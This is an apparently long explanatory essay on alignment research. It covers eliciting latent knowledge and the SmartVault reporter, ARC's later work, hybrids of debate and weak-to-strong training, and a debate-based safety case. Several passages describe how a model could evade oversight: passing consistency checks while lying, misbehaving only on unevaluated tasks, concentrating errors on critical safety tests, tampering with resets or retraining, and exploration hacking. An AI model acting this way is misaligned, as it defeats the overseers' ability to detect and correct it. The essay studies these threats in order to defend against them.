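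To defeat this penalty, the breaker needs a case where computing what the owner will believe takes less time than computing what is true. Suppose the thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, a reporter can infer that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may select a reporter that uses it.

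The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many cases and penalize suspicious patterns. Suppose the vault's actions sometimes include repeated access to one location in memory, which makes tampering much more likely for reasons people don't understand. When this happens, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond will look safe about 50% of the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond would consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore divides the 50% evenly between them:

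| When the vault accesses that memory location | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of both, if they were independent | About 0.5% | About 6% |
| Chance of both, according to the reporter | About 0.5% | Less than 1% |

The human simulator reports both explanations for the footage together far less often than its other answers would suggest, because a person who has one explanation no longer needs the other. Penalizing this pattern would favour the direct translator.

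However, a reporter could learn to pass the consistency checks without becoming honest. It could start with the simulated answers, look for patterns that would expose it, and change some answers to remove them. It would need some knowledge of where people's expectations are wrong, but a model only slightly better than the human's might supply this with much less computation than running the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

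Another proposal was to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors, since a translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator needs only the footage and actions. The breaker's reporter avoids the penalty by spot-checking the predictor and giving nonsensical answers if it isn't the expected one.

### What the prize contest added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Including 24 honourable mentions, the awards totalled $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples ARC had already listed, and ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

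One winning proposal required the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a fake screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything has changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond, so a penalty on sudden changes would count against it. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores facts in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also change suddenly.

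Other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. If direct translation is the simplest policy for a weak predictor, each later reporter may need only a small update to stay honest, but a larger one to switch to human simulation. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers hold a similar, optimistic view. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point starts modelling the world in a second, unrelated way. An honest reporter would then need a whole new translator all at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler.

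### Worst cases and measured biases

People who agree that researchers should study what training selects still disagree about how. ARC wanted a method that would work however the predictor thought, and did not propose measuring which reporters current training tends to produce and then relying on the result. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another.

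Other researchers study existing models. The research group EleutherAI points out on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that people often write false things, so training a model to continue their text doesn't amount to training it to tell the truth. EleutherAI builds on CCS, a method that searches a model's internal activity for a signal that has opposite values for a statement and its negation. The agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* also takes this approach. Developers can learn from this kind of work how often a problem occurs in practice, which they can't learn from ARC's game, but the findings may not hold for the next generation of models.

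In 2021 Christiano still believed that developers would need something like iterated amplification and imitative generalization to avoid the instrumental policy, so he did not see the study of generalization as a replacement for protocols. His view had changed only in that he expected a working combination to look more like the simple question-answering strategy than he had before.

The ELK report's practical advice has the same mixture. If Christiano and colleagues were handed a powerful AI system with very little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat an action as problematic if any reporter reported tampering. Only one reporter would then have to detect the problem, but the approach breaks down if training rewards any of them for raising alarms. They would also push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling "as far as we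 can" to improve the labels.

### ARC's later work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned from designing penalties to explaining how networks work. For a time it described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, with formal verification, which proves properties of computer programs. Its researchers then worked on estimating the probability of rare model behaviour. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

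The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, illustrates the approach with prime numbers. Suppose we score each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and want the average score. We check 1,000 numbers and find that 540 score +1 and 460 score −1, for a total of 80. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08. A "mechanistic" estimate starts with an argument that the two scores should be about equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore assumes that the unchecked scores cancel out, leaving a total of 80 and an average of 80 ÷ 2³⁰, or less than one ten-millionth.

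Developers overseeing a model make the same kind of assumption as in sampling when they expect its unchecked answers to resemble its checked ones. ARC wants to estimate a model's behaviour without assuming this about any part of the model. If it succeeds, developers could estimate from a network's parameters how often it would do something catastrophic, even if they had never seen it do so, and then train the network to reduce that estimate.

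The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still far from this. It has an estimator for simple networks that is more efficient than sampling, on average over randomly chosen parameters, and has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate. The idea closest to the SmartVault problem is a detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Work on it is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

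*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the difficulty that such explanations would have to account for any scheming in a model, even though the scheming contributes nothing to its performance, without also covering everything else that contributes nothing. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the post's questions in 2026 than a year earlier, but wasn't sure critics would find them more comforting.

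In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He considers research on generalization promising but worries that its approaches would all fail together, because very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details. He has a similar worry about monitoring and control, which he expects to stop working once people with untrusted advisers can't recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

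He presents ARC as a backup for those cases. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should instead build scientific understanding, with a small share going to the most promising fundamentally new methods.

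### From counterexamples to priorities

The SmartVault argument supports the claim that protocols can't guarantee an honest reporter. If that were a reason to put less effort into protocols, it would also be a reason to put less into regularizers. Every penalty that Christiano and colleagues analysed in detail had a counterexample too, though they considered some of those counterexamples weak.

The case for work on selection is that something other than labels has to separate the two reporters. Protocols can't do this alone, but that doesn't show how likely researchers are to succeed at it. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible.

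Better protocols might also make the selection problem easier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that its "human simulator" stands for a model that simulates people helped by AI, which was itself helped by people and other AI systems, and so on. Such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to beat the direct translator, or it might answer every question correctly. ARC thinks either is possible but wants an argument before relying on it. It also warns against training on a series of better and better evaluators in the hope that the model will extrapolate to the truth, since the model could instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than any in the series.

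A protocol designer can also reply that a counterexample shows a failure is possible but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues say that a training method must not fail in the breaker's world "regardless of how likely that is". The counterexample would be equally valid whether training produced a human simulator half the time or one time in a million, but the sensible research budget would be very different. They find it plausible that training on easy questions could lead to honesty on hard ones, and they admit that their example of a predictor that defeats the complexity penalty isn't particularly realistic.

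In ARC's defence, nobody knows these probabilities for future systems, and a worst-case method would work without them. This uncertainty is a good reason to look for such a method if there is a fair chance of finding one. If there isn't, it is a reason to measure how training behaves, work that ARC left to others.

Someone could accept every counterexample and still put protocols first. Christiano and colleagues describe optimists who expect ELK to become a problem only for superintelligent AI. These optimists would use debate or recursive reward modelling to train weaker systems whose work people can break into understandable pieces, and have those systems help solve the rest of alignment. The protocols need to work only until alignment is solved, so a human simulator that appears later does not count against their plan.

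## The case for treating the two as one problem

Oversight protocols such as debate strengthen the overseer, in the hope of keeping it ahead of the model, while weak-to-strong methods such as regularizers help the model learn more than a weaker overseer knows. In the same training run, debate changes the labels and a regularizer changes which policy the model learns from them. Ansh Radhakrishnan and co-authors (2023) therefore want researchers to treat the two as one research direction.

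Researchers had a practical reason to keep the two apart in 2023. Debate experiments need a weak model that can at least follow instructions, while generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap between the models is wide. OpenAI's first weak-to-strong experiments used models as small as GPT-2 to supervise models as large as GPT-4, and GPT-2 is far too weak to judge a debate. Radhakrishnan expected the two fields to need somewhat different experiments for a while, but thought they should merge by the time models could threaten humanity.

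In one of Radhakrishnan's examples of a combined method, a rater compares two answers from a model, asks the model to criticize both, picks one, and records how confident they are in the choice. Developers then train a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with an extra term in the training objective that favours confident predictions. In another example, a person splits up a task and delegates the parts to a weak model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the combined answers. The developers add random noise to those answers, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than how to simulate the person and the weak model.

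### The same tests for both

If the two approaches solve the same problem, developers can score them on the same tests. In a sandwiching experiment, the model knows more than its overseer but less than some experts, who supply the right answers. The experimenters hide those answers from the overseer and measure how well the model does after training. They can test a protocol, a regularizer or a combination of the two. A weaker language model can replace the human overseer.

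Sandwiching assumes that the model isn't scheming. For models that might be, Radhakrishnan proposes a contest in which a red team produces copies of the model that try to undermine a method, and a blue team has to get good results with those copies. The contest may be unfair to some weak-to-strong methods. For example, if a method reads the model's internal activity, the organizers have to let the red team reshape that activity, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do as freely. Radhakrishnan doesn't see how developers could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, though he doesn't consider this fatal.

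A commenter on the post went further and expected that some protocols could do well in such a contest, but no weak-to-strong method could. The commenter therefore considered protocols the more reliable response to a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody can evaluate its work. This is a serious objection to treating the two as interchangeable. A scheming model can fit every label it receives and still misbehave elsewhere. Changing how it learns from the labels may not expose it, but an opponent in a debate might. However, this is the commenter's expectation, not a result, and protocols can't help with questions beyond their reach either.

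Radhakrishnan thinks models will eventually have to generalize from easy tasks to hard ones, but probably not until after AI has become powerful enough to transform society. Before then, developers may have an alternative, because the tasks that people can judge aren't always the easier ones. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as alignment research, and people may be better at judging it only because they have worked on it for much longer. Developers could train a model on hard subjects that people judge well, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to alignment research. Radhakrishnan thinks this is probably easier than generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones, at least between technical subjects, but he is less hopeful about generalizing from cryptography to population ethics.

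Developers could also run sandwiching experiments on these subjects with the model they plan to deploy. However, a scheming model could probably tell cryptography from alignment research and misbehave only on the latter.

### Leike's hybrids

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed eight ways to combine the two approaches in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). He thought either could be enough on its own if it worked perfectly, but expected developers to use a mixture and settle the details through engineering.

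| Combination | Part played by the protocol | Part played by generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling with weak-to-strong training | People compare answers with AI help | A strong reward model learns from their choices |
| Debate with weak-to-strong training | People judge some debates | A strong model extends their verdicts to new debates |
| Task decomposition with weak-to-strong training | Models split a task until no part will split further | A strong reward model scores the smallest parts |
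| Weak-to-strong training first | Developers use the resulting model inside a protocol | A strong model learns from human examples or ratings |
| Protocol first | A model learns under the protocol | Weak-to-strong training then improves that model |
| Division of labour | People supervise every task they can judge with help | The model generalizes to the other tasks |
| Generalization as a check | A model learns under the protocol | A reward model trained on human labels evaluates it |
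| Protocol as a check | People with an AI assistant look for problems in the model's behaviour | A reward model trained on human labels trains the model |

The division of labour requires what Leike calls a "leap of faith on generalization". Developers may have plenty of evidence that the method works in other cases, and may check a few of these at great expense, but they have to trust it on the rest. Leike says he is not a fan of this, because a superhuman model could recognize the leap, much as it could recognize a level-four task, and choose that moment to turn on its developers.

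He would rather use weak-to-strong training where developers can check the results in other ways. It could reduce the number of human judgments a protocol needs, or provide a second assessment of a model trained under one.

Many of the hybrids need a strong reward model trained with weaker supervision. Leike pointed out that his team had not yet studied how well such a reward model would hold up when another model trained against it and could exploit its mistakes. A more basic difficulty, which Leike described in his 2024 talk, was that students trained to be reward models barely outperformed their weak supervisors, although the method had worked better on other language tasks.

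Another of Leike's reasons for using many methods together is that each can check the model's consistency. A model's answer to a question should agree with its answers to the parts of the question, its own criticism of the answer, the answers of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods, and whatever researchers can learn from the model's internals. A model that passes all of these checks is either honest or an extremely consistent liar, and each new check makes consistent lying harder. Developers need enough checks that even their best model could not pass them all while lying. Nobody knows how many that is, and Christiano and colleagues have already described a human simulator that edits its answers to pass consistency checks.

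### A budget of four orders of magnitude

Leike also made a rough estimate of how much each approach would have to contribute. He was aiming at models with up to 4 orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective pretraining compute than human-level models. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware. Superintelligence, in his usage, would need more than 10 orders of magnitude. He hoped a model within the smaller range could do alignment research well enough to find a way to align the larger ones.

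| Source | Orders of magnitude | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weak-to-strong training | 1 | 10 |
| Evaluation being easier than generation | 1–2 | 10–100 |
| Oversight protocols and other techniques | 1–2 | 10–100 |
| Total | 3–5 | 1,000–100,000 |

He had some evidence for the second row from OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. There, the workers' ability to evaluate answers was worth about 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than their ability to write them. He called the overall figure of 4 an educated guess with large error bars, partly because models and people are good at different things, so a model that beats human researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at some.

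The budget makes the case for a joint programme more concrete, since a shortfall in one row leaves more for the others to cover. If plain weak-to-strong training contributes nothing on reward modelling, protocols and other techniques have to cover 2 to 3 orders of magnitude instead of 1 to 2. But the contributions may not be additive, because protocols also depend on evaluation being easier than generation and so may stop helping at about the same point as unaided evaluation.

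### How better labels affect selection

A protocol can also influence which reporter training selects by changing how many predictable mistakes the labels contain. Such mistakes favour the human simulator, as Christiano noted in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, his 2021 post on training models to answer honestly. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how large this advantage could be.

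When a model gives a label probability p, its loss on that label is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 100%. Language models are commonly trained to minimize a sum of losses of this kind.

Suppose developers have 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and 100 of them (1%) are wrong in ways that someone who understood the raters could predict. The direct translator has the right answers but can't tell which labels are wrong. The best it can do is to give each right answer a probability of 99%. It then pays 0.0145 bits for each of the 9,900 correct labels and 6.64 bits for each of the 100 wrong ones:

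9,900 × 0.0145 + 100 × 6.64 ≈ 808 bits

The human simulator predicts the raters' mistakes, so its loss is almost zero. If a protocol reduces the errors to 10 in 10,000 labels (0.1%), the direct translator can be more confident, and its total loss is only about 114 bits. With no errors, neither reporter has any loss, and inductive bias determines which one is learned.

Now suppose that training also favours simple reporters, and that the human simulator takes 500 bits more to describe than the direct translator. At a 1% error rate, training still favours the human simulator, by 808 − 500 = 308 bits. At 0.1%, it favours the direct translator by 500 − 114 = 386 bits. Better labels here change which reporter training selects without any research on inductive bias, but only because the bias already favours the direct translator.

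The protocol might also help by making the human simulator more complex. To predict the verdict of a judge who has heard a debate, the simulator has to work out what the debaters would say as well as how the judge would react. If this adds 200 bits to its description, the direct translator wins by 586 bits. The increase could be much smaller, though, because a model that has learned to debate might be able to reuse that ability.

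If the predictor is so large that the direct translator takes millions of bits more to describe than the human simulator, the protocol doesn't change which one is selected, because it removes a penalty of only 808 bits. Real training also doesn't pick whichever reporter has the shortest description, so the calculation gives at most a rough idea of the pressure that label errors create.

The number of predictable errors matters as well as their rate. If the developers use the protocol to produce a million labels at the 0.1% error rate, the direct translator incurs a penalty of about 11,400 bits, far more than it did for 10,000 less accurate labels. Random errors don't have this effect, since neither reporter can predict them and both incur the same penalty.

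Some errors seem predictable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites evidence that training on human labels can lead models to imitate human mistakes. A protocol may also introduce predictable errors. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, for one pair of models, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A student that could predict the critic's mistakes could therefore predict many of the judge's.

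Developers can avoid some errors by not labelling doubtful cases. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter noted that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that a model has to understand people fairly well to predict which wording they would choose. This gives the human simulator an advantage even if every label is true. Christiano replied that he would penalize a policy only when its answer was unambiguously worse than another. A reply under *a problem and three ideas*, another post on the same problem, likewise recommends judging only "slam dunk" comparisons. A protocol could produce more such comparisons and help developers recognize the cases they should leave unlabelled.

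### Experiments that combine them

In most experiments on the combination, a weak model labels questions with help from a stronger one, and a strong student then trains on the labels. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can score both the labels and the student.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model as the weak supervisor of a 7-billion-parameter student. The supervisor judged whether answers to science exam questions were correct. Another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model helped it, either by supplying background knowledge or by debating a second copy for three rounds.

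| Help for the weak supervisor | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, combining 11 runs | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, after three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background knowledge improved the labels by 7.3 percentage points but the student by only 2.2. Even without it, the student scored 15 points above its labels, so it evidently had not just learned to predict what the weak supervisor would say. The student could probably already get right much of what the background knowledge corrected in the labels.

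Debate made the labels slightly worse. In one case, the weak model correctly rejected the claim that organic chemistry studies hydrogen, then accepted it after reading arguments for and against. Sang and colleagues suggest that the debaters followed instructions poorly, that the long transcripts confused the small judge model, and that debate may not suit factual questions.

Sang and colleagues also tried improving the labels without a protocol, by combining several weak models based on GPT-2. One method raised label accuracy from 69.4% to 71.4%, and the largest student then scored 73.8%. Another raised label accuracy to 71.9%, but the student scored only 73.1%. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to judge a protocol by its label accuracy alone. The researchers suspect that the first method preserved more variety among the weak models.

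Debate did better in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by Lang, Huang and Li. They used two Qwen models, a weak one with 7 billion parameters and a strong one with 14 billion. For each question, two copies of the strong model argued for opposing answers over three turns. The weak model learned from true labels to pick the right answer, given the question and the debate transcript. Lang and colleagues trained four such weak models, each on a different set of debates, and averaged their predictions to make labels for the student.

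| Task | Unaided weak model | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading questions) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferences about chatbot answers) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

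Lang and colleagues also report how much each method closed the gap between the unaided weak model and the student trained on true labels. On SciQ, debate closed (92.6 − 90.0) ÷ (93.4 − 90.0), or 76%, compared with 44% for ordinary weak labels. Debate gained only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, and the percentages look large because the gaps are so small. On AnthropicHH, debate closed 70% of the gap, but every model scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give on a balanced two-way task, so the result is very weak evidence on whether debate helps with human preferences.

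Much of the gain came from using four different sets of debates. A single weak model with debate transcripts improved the student by 0.2 points on three tasks and not at all on the fourth. Four weak models that shared the same transcripts did only slightly better than one. Longer debates didn't help, and accuracy fell after three turns. Lang and colleagues attribute this drop to the strong model's difficulty with long transcripts.

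Lang and colleagues measure the percentage of the gap closed from the unaided weak model, so it also combines the improvement in the labels with whatever the student learned beyond them. A larger size difference between the models would make a better test. Lang and colleagues chose a 7-billion-parameter weak model because models from the GPT-2 family couldn't work with debate transcripts, but this left a student only twice the size of its supervisor. They also acknowledge that their method is expensive.

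More recent work has used protocols during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge rewards a model that learns by reinforcement. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly.) To imitate weak oversight, the experimenters turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when the model answered, an opponent replied and the model spoke again. They were less reliable without that last turn, and least reliable when the judge saw only the answer. The trained model's accuracy on held-out questions followed the same order. In preliminary experiments with a judge that didn't have these limits, the last turn had made no difference, and the paper describes the evidence for extra turns as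 tentative.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the weak model to judge answers right or wrong. The strong model answers a question several times, and the weak model criticizes each answer. A frozen copy of the strong model receives the criticism, and the version in training learns to behave as that copy does without receiving it. The weak model doesn't need the right answer, as long as its criticism helps the strong model use its own knowledge and doesn't mislead it. This method merges the two approaches more fully than the experiments with labels do, because the criticism works only by drawing out knowledge the strong model already has.

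Other researchers improve the training data without a protocol. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate model to keep only the reliable weak labels, while *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the student's own labels where the student is predicted to know the answer. But Shi, Cheng and colleagues warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that removing wrong labels can also remove hard questions and leave the student worse at them. A protocol that corrected wrong labels instead of removing them would avoid this problem.

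All of these experiments use questions with known answers, and most use a weak model as the judge instead of a person. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates that people respond to debates differently. If so, experiments with weak judges could understate how much debate improves human labels.

### Dividing the next million dollars

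Researchers who accept the joint view still have to decide what to work on next. A simple model can help show what that decision depends on. Its numbers, like those in the label calculation, are invented for illustration.

Let r be the share of questions that a protocol can settle, and g the share of the remaining questions that the model answers well through generalization. Let q be the chance that the behaviour the model learned in training persists when people use it. Then

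value = q × (r + (1 − r) × g)

With r = 0.6, g = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the protocol settles 60 of every 100 questions and generalization covers 20 of the other 40. The model has learned to answer 80 well, but there is only a 50% chance that this behaviour lasts, so the value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| Change | New value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raise q from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Raise r from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.425 | 0.025 |
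| Raise g from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Raising q helps most because it affects all 80 questions. Raising r or g adds only a few questions, and there is a 50% chance that those gains disappear in use. This favours research on whether good behaviour persists, which is partly a question about inductive bias. But the order depends on the starting values. If r and g are both 0.1 and q is 0.9, raising either r or g by 0.1 gains 0.081, while raising q by 0.1 gains only 0.019, because the model has little good behaviour to preserve.

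The order can also change when costs are included. Suppose it would take $40 million to raise q by 0.1, $5 million to raise r by 0.1 and $10 million to raise g by 0.1. Each $10 million would then gain 0.05 if spent on r, but only 0.02 if spent on q or g. With the original starting values, q is the best investment only if raising it costs less than 3.2 times as much as raising r and less than 4 times as much as raising g. A researcher who thinks q matters most could still put protocols first, because there are known ways to improve protocols and nobody knows what it would cost to make good behaviour last.

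The model also assumes that r and g are independent, which the experiment with background knowledge gives some reason to doubt. Suppose a better protocol settles 10 more of the 100 questions. If the AI would have answered all 10 well without it, the protocol adds no value. If the AI would have answered all 10 badly, the gain is 0.05, twice the figure in the table. So a protocol adds the most value on questions where generalization fails, and protocol designers need research on generalization to identify those questions.

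Better labels may also raise g by making the direct translator more likely, in which case the table understates the benefit of improving the protocol. The model gives every question equal weight, although one wrong answer about a hidden attack could matter more than thousands of right answers to science exam questions.

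## How much is left to generalization when training never stops

In the model of research spending above, q stood for the chance that an AI's good behaviour lasts after release. Developers might keep q close to 1 by never ending the training. After release, they would keep judging the AI's work with a protocol such as debate and training it on those judgments. If this works, they can assume much less about how training generalizes, which strengthens the case for putting protocols first.

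### Low stakes

Paul Christiano made this argument in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers then care only about the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Sorting a company's email might qualify, but controlling a dam would not. The definition also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control away from people.

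When training never stops and no single mistake does much harm, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. The model may do badly for a while on a new kind of input, but developers retrain it on the new cases and it adapts. The mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm overall.

Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the model makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano wants the model's total loss, compared with an aligned model's, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The average loss per decision would then shrink towards zero, because √T grows more slowly than T. Mathematicians can prove such bounds when the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. It isn't convex for neural networks, but Christiano still expected something similar to hold for them.

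His formal argument assumes that developers can score each decision perfectly. Buhl and colleagues allow for imperfect scores by adding a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of decisions that the model still gets wrong after training has succeeded. The table shows what this does when ρ is $10, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.1%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores constant factors.)

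| Decisions so far | Loss while adapting | Loss from remaining errors | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | 11 cents |
| 100 million | $1 million | $1 million | 2 cents |
| 10 billion | $10 million | $100 million | 1.1 cents |

Adapting costs almost nothing per decision in the end, but the remaining errors cost one cent per decision however long the training continues.

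Some of those errors come from questions the judge can't settle. The SmartVault's owner could retrain the reporter every night on that day's footage, and the human simulator would never be penalized, because the owner labels each case after seeing the same footage. Continued training therefore narrows the gap between training and deployment, but the reporter must still generalize from questions the judge can settle to questions it can't. Christiano called that generalization "a core issue" that he couldn't cleanly separate from finding a good objective. He also warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety, since a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

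So the low-stakes argument favours protocols, provided that their verdicts are right.

### A research model in a sealed datacentre

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an imagined AI company that uses a model for its own AI research. One copy of the model advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, such as how a computer-using agent should store its context, and has about 12 hours to do what would take people one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

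The company asks no questions that involve value judgements, and the model is only somewhat better than people at research. Buhl and colleagues mainly worry that it will sabotage the research, for example by faking data. They also list malicious code and escape from the datacentre as threats, but analyse only sabotage in detail.

Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results. They check the finished paper more strictly. They train a copy of the model to assess it, hold several debates about it, and use it only if it passes every debate.

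The argument that this would be safe has four main claims:

| Claim | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best | Evidence that they haven't avoided strategies that would score well |
| Debaters who play this well are wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases | A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and good human input |
| In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε | Continued training |
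| With that error rate, the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome | A setting in which serious harm takes many bad actions |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

### Whether good play leads to true answers

Nobody can check the answers to the hardest questions directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure called M. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every line of reasoning. Running it would take far too much computation. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

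Debate and M can disagree if a debater wins with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The sketch relies on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each one is. Buhl and colleagues hope that this makes obfuscated arguments lose. The protocol only answers questions whose answers don't flip when the estimates change slightly. It returns no answer to the rest, which is safe but not very useful.

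Whether M's answers are true depends largely on whether the judges make consistent errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the answers are known, and measuring how often the judges are right. But they acknowledge that good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers, so the developer would be relying on an assumption about how people's judgment generalizes.

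A commenter on the forum version of the sketch, posted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), worried that debates would raise kinds of questions that judges had never considered. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, replied that the team was looking for protocols that report uncertainty in such cases. He conceded that the method would not be competitive if too many important questions were like this.

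This part of the safety case favours work on protocols. A better protocol could lower ε′, or at least withhold an answer when the judges are likely to be wrong, and continued training alone can't do either.

### A thousand errors

If the developer establishes an error rate of 0.1%, the model may still make 1,000 errors over a million actions. These are harmless if they are minor and scattered, but could be fatal in the worst case, where the model can choose where they occur. Learning theory usually gives a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as random, as UK AISI explains in its alignment team's research agenda.

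For example, suppose 100 of the million actions are critical because they decide whether the company's next model passes its safety tests. If errors are random, the chance of at least one among these 100 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A model that chooses its errors could get all 100 wrong and everything else right. Its error rate would be 0.01%, a tenth of what the guarantee allows, so it would look more reliable than an honest model that makes random mistakes.

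Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. They then ask how many bad actions the model would need to sabotage a piece of research, and whether it could take that many in one run. In a run of 10,000 actions, the model makes about 10 errors, so it almost certainly can't carry out a plan that needs 100 bad actions, but it could easily carry out one that needs 5.

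This reasoning requires the runs to be separate. The million actions are spread over a hundred runs, and their 1,000 errors would be more than enough for the larger plan if the model could carry it out across runs. The developers reset the datacentre to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the model might interfere with the reset, or that its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

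The repeated debates about the finished paper raise a similar difficulty. If each debate independently has a 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that five debates all miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if all the judges share a blind spot that hides the flaw, extra debates don't make them any more likely to catch it.

One author agreed with a sceptical commenter that the low-stakes claim was "the weakest part" of the sketch. The model might persuade the staff to relax the rules, or tamper with its own continued training. The author called the claim a stopgap that let the team concentrate on the rest of the sketch.

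Even so, counting bad actions is one of the better arguments for the protocol side. It assumes that the model is as malicious as its training allows, so within a well-secured datacentre the developer doesn't need to know which motives training selected, though they do need to know that the 0.1% figure is correct.

### Behaviours a model never tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that score well, but only if the model tries them. A debater might avoid certain strong counterarguments to keep people from learning about them, an example of what researchers call exploration hacking. Its scores would then level off, much as they would if it had nothing left to learn.

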